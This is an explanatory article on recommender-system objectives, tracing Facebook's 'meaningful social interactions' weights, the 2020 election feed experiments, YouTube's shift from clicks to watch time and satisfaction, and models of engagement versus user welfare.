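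Every model therefore had to pass an engagement test, whatever its purpose, but Facebook did not require a similar test of how models that raised engagement affected what people knew. The threshold still left managers some discretion. Facebook kept the feed's quality terms even though removing them raised activity in the short run, and in 2018 its chief executive said he was prepared to lose some engagement on purpose.

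### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product managers to change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed, described the aim as connecting more with people and consuming less media alone. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than talking to others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

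Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen later gave to Congress. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

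The new metric was called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Staff had just over a month to decide how much each action should count, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts the authors would go on to write. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting. These are the values for the first half of 2018:

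| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they put at 5 or 30 points depending on the type. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

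The survey findings only partly support these weights. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers. But many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentioned no questions about the content of the posts or comments.

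According to Narayanan's reconstruction, the feed's ranking formula, like X's, was a weighted sum of predicted actions, with these points as the weights and the closeness number as a multiplier.

Facebook used MSI to rank posts, to decide which ranking changes to launch, and to set the News Feed team's goals. Had it used a different measure for each, it might have noticed conflicts between its objectives. Because it used the same measure for all three, if the weights were wrong, a change that exploited the error would look like an improvement in ranking, qualify for launch, and count toward the team's goals.

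The following example uses invented probabilities for two posts to show the effect the weights could have. One post is a clinic's notice about where to get a flu vaccine, and the other mocks one side in a dispute over local schools.

| Action | Points | Clinic: chance | Clinic: score | Quarrel: chance | Quarrel: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 |
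| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.26 | | 0.83 |

The user is more likely to respond to the clinic's notice, but the quarrelsome post scores three times as high, with almost three-quarters of its score coming from comments. The comments "This is a disgraceful lie" and "Thank you, booked for Tuesday" each earn 30 points. The formula does not measure whether anyone found out where to get vaccinated.

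The closeness multiplier can correct this in some cases. If the people arguing are strangers, the second score falls to 0.25, just below that of a clinic notice discussed by close friends, whose activity counts at full weight. But when both posts are public and attract mainly strangers, both scores fall by the same factor and the order stays the same. The multiplier helps friends' posts compete with public ones, as Facebook intended, but the feed also went on using the same points to rank news, health advice and politics against each other.

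In some countries, getting public information was a major use of Facebook. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts told Metz that people in Myanmar saw it more as a news service than a personal network. Friendship on Facebook may also have become a weaker sign of closeness. In an internal presentation from May 2018, which Gizmodo later published, an employee argued that with good ranking, adding friends has almost no downside, since their dull posts never appear. A friend link then means only that the other person might one day post something interesting. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that other employees disagreed.

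### What Facebook's staff found

The change did some good by the company's own measures. It slowed the decline in comments, and in tests in August 2018 it mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the time people spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 research note that Metz describes recorded an increase in time spent looking at the feed.

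In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, however, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. In India the emphasis on MSI reduced the number of daily users on Android phones, and by the end of September Facebook was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

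The most serious complaints concerned public content. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals struggled. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had reason to complain, since it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year, but Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern in their own data. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. The researchers also examined 13 other publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

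Political parties in several countries also told Facebook that the change pushed them toward negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, and parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively may be glad to blame Facebook. Still, publishers and parties with different interests described the same incentive, which is the one the points would create. The weights affected which posts people saw and, if these accounts are right, also influenced what publishers and parties wrote.

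Data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again, regardless of what the user seeing the post was likely to do. In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed applying it more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so management was judging the fix by the same metric that had caused the problem.

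### Which weights Facebook cut

In 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, partly because choosing an emoji takes an extra step and suggests a stronger response. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces the later cuts through the internal documents. Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions from 5 to 4 in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, low-quality political news and anti-vaccine posts. In 2020 Facebook lowered all reactions to 1.5, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

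After the last change, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall, so concern for engagement may not explain every delay. A similar proposal had failed in 2019 because managers were reluctant to treat some emotions differently from others. In another case, a former researcher told Hao that policy staff had stopped a detector of medical misinformation because it affected conservative users more than liberal ones, though a spokesperson denied any pattern of such decisions.

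Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's headline on the story singled out anger when the extra weight applied to every new emoji. The story's own figures support the objection. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so with equal weights love contributed about 25 times as many points. The formula was not built to reward anger, but harm came from the particular posts where angry reactions were concentrated, and site-wide totals would not have shown it.

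In 2020, the weight of a reshare fell from as much as 30 points to 1.5, but the weight of comments stayed high. Narayanan suspects that this fix also backfired, because posts that provoke comments gained relative to everything else, though he says he would need more documents to know. The example above is consistent with his suspicion. If the reactions to the clinic's notice are all "love", those to the quarrelsome post are all "angry", and a significant comment still earns 30 points, then under the weights of late 2020 the notice scores 0.20 and the quarrelsome post 0.65, still about three times as much.

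Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts after scoring them, typically by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Halving was least effective on these posts, because half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

Facebook's account deserves some weight. Its spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested the scale three times before launch. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people exploit any optimisation and that Facebook employed an integrity team to deal with it. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, noted that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing since long before social media. In addition, a critic selected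 the documents, and people whose job was to find problems wrote many of them. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook knew and decided, but weaker evidence that the feed changed anyone's political views. Testing that claim requires experiments with a comparison group.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academic researchers and Meta (then called Facebook) ran such experiments around the 2020 US election. In the first, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, and compared them over three months with users who kept the normal ranking (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

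People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the ranking was increasing use as its designers intended. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggests that engagement ranking doesn't always favour unreliable material. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

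The second experiment removed all reshared posts from users' feeds for three months. According to a summary of *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. The change had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions, but they knew less about the news by the end. Facebook's data scientists had identified reshares as a main way misinformation spread, but reshares evidently also spread a good deal of ordinary news.

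A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but eight attitudes that the researchers had specified in advance did not measurably change. The sample was large enough to make the estimates precise, so a large effect during the experiment is unlikely.

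Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a problem with the chronological experiment in a letter to *Science*, the journal that had published the experiment. After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to the News Feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, users who kept the normal ranking were therefore seeing a version with less misinformation than usual. Bagchi and colleagues argued that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation compared with a chronological feed.

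Guess and colleagues responded with their own letter, Courthouse News reported. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them. Because participants were randomly assigned, the study is still a fair comparison with the feed Facebook was running at the time. But the criticism limits what the results show about the feed in ordinary months, and it affects the finding on untrustworthy content most.

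Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the results added to evidence that social media has little meaningful effect on key political attitudes, according to *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*, an AFP report published by Inquirer. The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, were more careful in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. They said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes, but that they did not know why. The period may have been too short, or people may have had too many other sources of information.

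The survey questions may also have been too general. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* cites an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, which also found that big ranking changes had no effect on users' sense of meaning or well-being. The researchers concluded that such surveys were probably unreliable for this purpose and recommended asking people about specific experiences with content.

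The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reordering a feed for three months changes a person's politics. They could not test whether the scoring formula changed what parties and publishers produced, a further limit that matters more for the case against MSI. Each experiment changed the feeds of a small sample while publishers and parties went on writing for everyone else. If the points led a Polish party to attack its opponents more often, users in both groups could see the attacks, and comparing the groups would not reveal the harm. Narayanan argues more generally that experiments on users rely on the assumption that one person's outcome does not depend on another's treatment, and that harms to a whole society break this assumption.

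### Political content reduced and then restored

Facebook had meanwhile begun to treat politics as a special case. In February 2021, a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol, it announced tests to reduce political content in the feed. By August it was extending tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post. Facebook was responding to user surveys and to criticism of how people had used the platform to organise protests against the election result. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

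Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, analysed 7.9 billion reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organisations from 2016 to early 2025. Meta extended the reduction to all users worldwide in July 2022, and in April 2023 it stopped the feed from showing several political posts in a row. The average news post received about 2,400 reactions in the year to March 2021 and about 520 from mid-2023 to early 2024, a fall of 78%.

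The news organisations had not cut back on posting, and visits to a sample of their websites stayed fairly stable. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's, rose by 78%. Talaga and colleagues use these pages to estimate what would have happened to news without the changes. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because posts that replaced news would gain reactions as a result. But the fall in reactions to news does not depend on the comparison, and the two sharpest drops happened around the time of changes that Meta had announced. Reactions are also only a proxy for views, which outsiders cannot see.

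The reduction affected good and bad sources alike. Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions around elections, so their reactions fell the most, but by 2023 outlets of every quality were at about the same low level. Facebook had found that engagement was a poor objective for news, and it responded by showing less news rather than replacing engagement with a measure of accuracy or usefulness.

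On 7 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would stop limiting political content. Average reactions to news posts rose from about 630 to about 1,190, roughly half the 2020 level. Talaga and colleagues estimate that the rise began in early December, but their margin of error includes the date of the announcement. Only low- and medium-quality outlets saw the increase. The data end on 13 February 2025, after only five weeks of the new policy and during a change of government, so the researchers could not tell whether the ranking or the news itself had caused those outlets' gains.

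## Why a measure that works for products can fail for information

Facebook eventually decided that engagement was a poor way to rank political posts. Online shops rely on similar measures, clicks and purchases, but seem to have less trouble with them. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) argues that many problems with recommenders ease when people make more decisions themselves or express their intent more clearly, as they do in shops and search engines. It adds that the most troubling side effects often come from feeds that scroll endlessly or play the next item automatically.

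### How buying differs from reading

Paying for something gives people a reason to think first. A customer who pays $60 for a kettle presumably expects it to be worth at least $60 to them, whereas a click on a headline shows only that the reader thought it worth a few seconds. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts that recommenders will be able to optimize for welfare instead of clicks as they start to use prices. Most news feeds don't price individual stories, so their recommenders have no such prices to learn from.

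Buyers can also often return a bad product and recover its price, but someone who crosses town to a disappointing restaurant cannot recover the time, as Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Similarly, a reader cannot recover half an hour spent on a misleading article, and the platform has already counted that half hour as engagement.

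However, refunds correct only the mistakes that customers notice and act on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites evidence that people also act against their own considered preferences when they buy groceries. A shop's ranking of goods by sales will reflect those lapses too.

Information also affects people who never chose it. A bad kettle mainly harms its buyer, but someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine may infect others, and someone who believes a false claim about a candidate may act on it in an election whose result binds everyone. Measures of reader satisfaction don't capture these harms. Products differ only in degree, since they can harm third parties too. Stray and colleagues (2021) mention product recommendations that damage the environment and driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods.

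A reader may never discover that an article was wrong. The owner of a leaking kettle finds out the first time it boils, but a reader in Ohio can't easily check a report from a distant war. Stray and colleagues note that verifying a single video can require finding and talking to a witness. Economists call things whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards "credence goods". Shops sell some of these too, such as vitamin pills, while the viewer of a comedy knows whether it was funny. The important distinction is therefore whether people can find out how good something is, and for much of the news they can't.

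Producers adapt to whatever a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can put effort into quality or use easier tricks, and an engagement measure that adds the two together. In one case with two competing creators, the paper finds an equilibrium in which neither uses tricks if the platform rewards only the effort put into quality, but a real platform can't observe that effort directly. Sellers of goods adapt too, with fake reviews and flattering photographs, but returns and complaints eventually expose some of them. Publishers can also adapt faster than manufacturers, because they can change a headline in an afternoon, while changing a physical product takes much longer.

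Hidden quality seems the most serious of these differences, because people demand refunds, leave bad reviews or cancel subscriptions only when they know something is wrong.

### When longer sessions bring less benefit

A platform that tried only to please its users could still harm them by assuming that people want whatever they do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

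Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self, which they call system 1 and system 2, and treats the considered self's preferences as the real ones. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise have done in the time one item takes.
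- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the content's "moreishness", the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item before the considered self can decide to leave.

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self is interested and gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the two phases gives:

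net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Users know roughly how much good a visit does them. If the expected net benefit is negative, they stay away.

Suppose that *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net benefit |
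|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Sessions grow by half while the user's benefit falls to zero. Every step would pass a test based on session length until the user suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

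Better content could have produced the same rise in viewing. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises from 0.9 to 14/15, sessions also average 15 items, but the user's benefit rises from 5 to 7.5. The platform can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

Moreishness is not always bad, since gripping content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, engagement rises and the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising but benefit falls, reaching zero at *p* ≈ 0.90, when the user views almost 19 items. An engagement measure that worked well at first would thus become misleading as *p* rose, even if nobody changed the measure.

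Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the most engaging content can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value, maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users. Some shops and some feeds meet these conditions, so the model does not separate all products from all information. For example, maximising engagement might serve users badly in a shop selling snacks but not on a site of science lectures.

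To find out which case it is in, a platform can ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths, or check whether fewer people visit while those who do stay longer. It can also suggest a break, which will make little difference to people who want to continue but will let the others leave. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

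Users can try to correct the platform themselves, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that profits from long sessions. Suppose livelier music keeps this person listening for ten tracks on average and calm music for four. The service will favour calm music only if the listener accepts livelier music less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. The listener therefore has to repeatedly turn down music that their impulsive self enjoys before the service favours the calm music they wanted from the start.

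The model assumes that users quit as soon as a platform does them more harm than good, so the worst a platform can do is take away all the benefit. Real users may stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. The considered self may also not always be right, since someone who plans to watch documentaries and ends up enjoying a comedy hasn't obviously made a mistake. Finally, the model measures only benefit to the user, so a false story that a reader wants and enjoys counts as a success.

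### What happens to whatever a measure leaves out

An objective may omit things such as accuracy and effects on other people. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that under certain conditions a system will reduce whatever its objective omits.

In one example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

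Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. The numbers below are invented to fit their formula, and assume that no quantity can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
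| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, because the system trades a little of the plentiful diversity and well-being for scarce revenue and engagement quality. Early tests would make the proxy look excellent. In the last step, raising the proxy by only 0.14 reduces total value by almost 1.9.

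The general result needs three conditions. First, people value every attribute, and having more of any one uses up some limited resource. Second, the proxy rises with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. Third, the system keeps optimising until it gets as close as it can to the highest proxy score available. If the system then settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute, spend the freed resource on one in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

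Driving an attribute to its minimum may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, for any level of total value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a compact set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to guarantee this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes total value below any given level, even if the proxy was chosen carefully and the optimisation goes as well as possible.

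A feed's diversity cannot fall without limit, and people usually intervene before an optimiser reaches its extreme, so the second theorem is more a description of a tendency than a forecast. The results also depend on attributes competing for the same resource, but a better prediction model can raise several attributes at once, in effect expanding what is feasible.

The minimum values matter most for repurposing. A shop's objective also omits much, including whether its goods are safe and whether customers regret buying them. But product-safety law, refunds and reviews limit how far safety and satisfaction can fall, and the shop can pursue sales within those limits. A news feed that adopts a similar objective does not gain similar protections for accuracy. This is an inference from the theorem, but it would explain how an equally incomplete measure could be adequate in one setting and harmful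 in another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time. If the system wastes nothing and people revise the proxy often enough, each round of optimisation improves total value until the most important attributes all matter equally. For this to work, the system must change the world slowly enough for people to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a related difficulty from economics, the principal–agent problem, in which a principal designs incentives for an agent whose actions it can observe only imperfectly.

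### Inferring value from behaviour

A platform could try to estimate value itself instead of adding missing attributes one by one. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this for Twitter notifications, borrowing a method psychologists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. They treated "the user values this" as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and clicks, replies and other actions as evidence about it. The objective is the probability that the user values an item, given all of those actions.

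The method needs an anchor, one action whose meaning the designers are confident about. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They rejected the "favorite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

They then drew a network showing which actions depend on others. For example, a user must click or open a notification before replying to the tweet. To estimate how often people click on notifications they value, they compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

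Suppose people click on 4% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued notifications is then 4%. Half of the chosen notifications are unvalued, so the valued half must have a click rate of 16% for the average to be 10%. Out of 1,000 chosen notifications, people click on 100, and 80 of those are valued, so a click indicates an 80% chance of value. Given similar estimates for the actions that precede "See less often", presses of that button show how strongly the other actions indicate value.

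From three days of Twitter's data, the full model estimated a 65% chance that a user valued a notification they had clicked on. The estimate was 77% if they watched a video, 84% if they followed a link and 93% if they replied. The model also learned that a long stay in the app was a good sign after someone opened a notification from their phone's home screen (91%), but not after they clicked on one inside the app (64%), because they were already using Twitter. Engineers could not express that difference in a simple weighted sum.

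These numbers depend heavily on the designers' assumptions. In an earlier version of the network, a click indicated only a 32% chance of value, lower than the 50% assumed before any behaviour was observed. Milli and colleagues discovered that people tend to click on a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often". Connecting both clicking and opening a notification to "See less often" doubled the estimate for clicks. They knew the earlier version was wrong because its results looked implausible, so both their expectations and the data shaped the measure.

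The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with random notifications. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, the chosen notifications would draw more clicks even if users valued them no more, and the researchers would mistake the effect of that training for value. They also did not check the results against surveys, although they list this among the tests that such a measure should pass.

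Even a perfect version of this method would measure value only as the user sees it. Readers who believe a false medical story have no reason to press "See less often". The method could help with the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the difference between what people do and what they want, but not with readers who want something because they are mistaken about it.

### YouTube's successive objectives

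YouTube has changed its objective several times to account for what earlier measures missed. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes how the site ranked videos after switching from clicks to watch time.

They used weighted logistic regression. The ordinary version learns the odds of a click from records of videos that users did or did not click on. YouTube's version counted each clicked video in proportion to how long the user watched it, and each ignored video once. For a given kind of video, the model therefore learned:

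odds = total watch time / number of times users ignored the video

The weighted odds for a video are its total watch time divided by the number of showings that didn't get a click. Since users ignore most suggestions, this is close to the average watch time per showing. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. One has a lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but people leave after half a minute, for a total of 50 minutes. The other gets 20 clicks and people watch for eight minutes, for a total of 160. Ranking by clicks puts the lurid video far ahead. Ranking by weighted odds puts the other video first, because its score is 160/980 = 0.16 and the lurid video's is 50/900 = 0.06.

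Stray and colleagues warned in 2021 that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that YouTube's autoplay starts the next video without making the viewer choose, so the considered self gets no natural chance to stop. YouTube also displays thumbnails of other videos, any of which might catch the impulsive self. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the number of suggestions that maximises viewing tends to be higher than the number that is best for the viewer, though it can be lower.

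YouTube later added measures of satisfaction. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, wrote in a 2021 blog post that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only those rated four or five as time well spent, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would rate them. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google, describes a ranking system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers balance the two with weights they set by hand.

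A satisfied viewer may still be misinformed. In January 2019 YouTube began to limit recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation such as false miracle cures. This shows that YouTube did not expect viewer surveys alone to deal with false information. It trained a model on the judgements of human evaluators to recognise such videos. At the end of the year it reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching them when they were recommended from channels the viewers did not subscribe to. The company calculated this figure itself, using its own definition of borderline.

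Independent audits have mostly studied the system since that change. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined surveys and browsing records from 1,181 Americans. A small group, most of whom already held strongly resentful views about race or gender, accounted for most viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels that can lead to them. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had automated accounts copy real users' viewing histories and then follow only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts' viewing was less partisan than the real users'. When an account with a heavily partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

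These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not drawing ordinary viewers into extremism in the early 2020s, but they can't show whether this was also true before 2019. If the limit on borderline videos partly explains the results, they are weak evidence about the effects of optimizing for watch time or satisfaction without that limit.

A 2022 Mozilla Foundation audit tested whether viewers can correct YouTube's recommendations. More than 22,000 volunteers shared data on what the site recommended after they rejected a video. Pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and pressing "Not interested" prevented 11%. Milli and colleagues had built their measure of value around such a button, but on YouTube these buttons evidently had a fairly small effect.

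### Evidence that recommendations help shoppers and viewers

Personalised ranking can still benefit its users. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised product rankings with a single bestseller list for everybody. Shoppers gained substantially from personalisation, though some gained much more than others.

In the largest recent test, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. These were routine changes, such as new training methods and different weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings.

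| Outcome | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Positive ratings given | +0.57% |
| Concentration of viewing on a few titles | −1.2% |

The effects are small because they come from two months of work on an already mature system. Aridor and colleagues compare them with an estimate that returning to matrix factorization, the technique from the Netflix Prize, would reduce the number of days with a play by 4%. The improved system also shifted viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly toward moderately popular ones. Recommenders tend to recommend hits when they have little data about other titles, and a better model needs less data to predict who would like a lesser-known film.

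More viewing does not prove more benefit, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows, and some of the Netflix results are slightly negative. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell a little, as did the share they rated positively, though the ratio of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people watched some extra titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these were worse matches. They tried to separate that effect from changes in the titles people would have watched anyway, but could not tell whether those titles had become better or worse.

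The rise in days with a play is more reassuring. In the model, people who feel that a service wastes their time visit less often, even if each visit gets longer. Here subscribers came back slightly more often, and the extra days can explain somewhat more than half of the increase in hours. All the researchers worked for Netflix, and they did not report how satisfied subscribers were with the service as a whole or whether more of them kept their subscriptions. Still, the evidence suggests that better recommendations helped viewers a little.

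Netflix has several advantages of a shop. Its customers pay, can cancel, and know whether they enjoyed a film, and their choice of film rarely harms anyone else. The company uses engagement as a proxy for long-term subscriber retention, so it has a reason to care whether subscribers regret what they watch. The study is therefore weak evidence about free news feeds.

### Whether satisfying preferences can justify a recommender

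Studies of clicks, purchases and plays usually treat people's choices as evidence that they are better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that researchers have never properly justified this inference. In the usual account, a recommender estimates what users prefer and then recommends items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this account morally justifies recommenders as well as describing how they work. It judges them by their effects on people's welfare, and it assumes that welfare means getting what one prefers.

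The account holds only if choices reveal preferences and satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommenders has no coherent theory of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on outdated economic ideas that behavioural scientists and philosophers have spent decades undermining. They therefore question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

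The examples in this section support them on both points. The user who wanted ten items and viewed fifteen made choices that did not reflect their considered preferences. A patient who sincerely wants to read about a miracle cure and enjoys an article about one has satisfied a preference but may be worse off. A recommender might also create the preference that it then satisfies.

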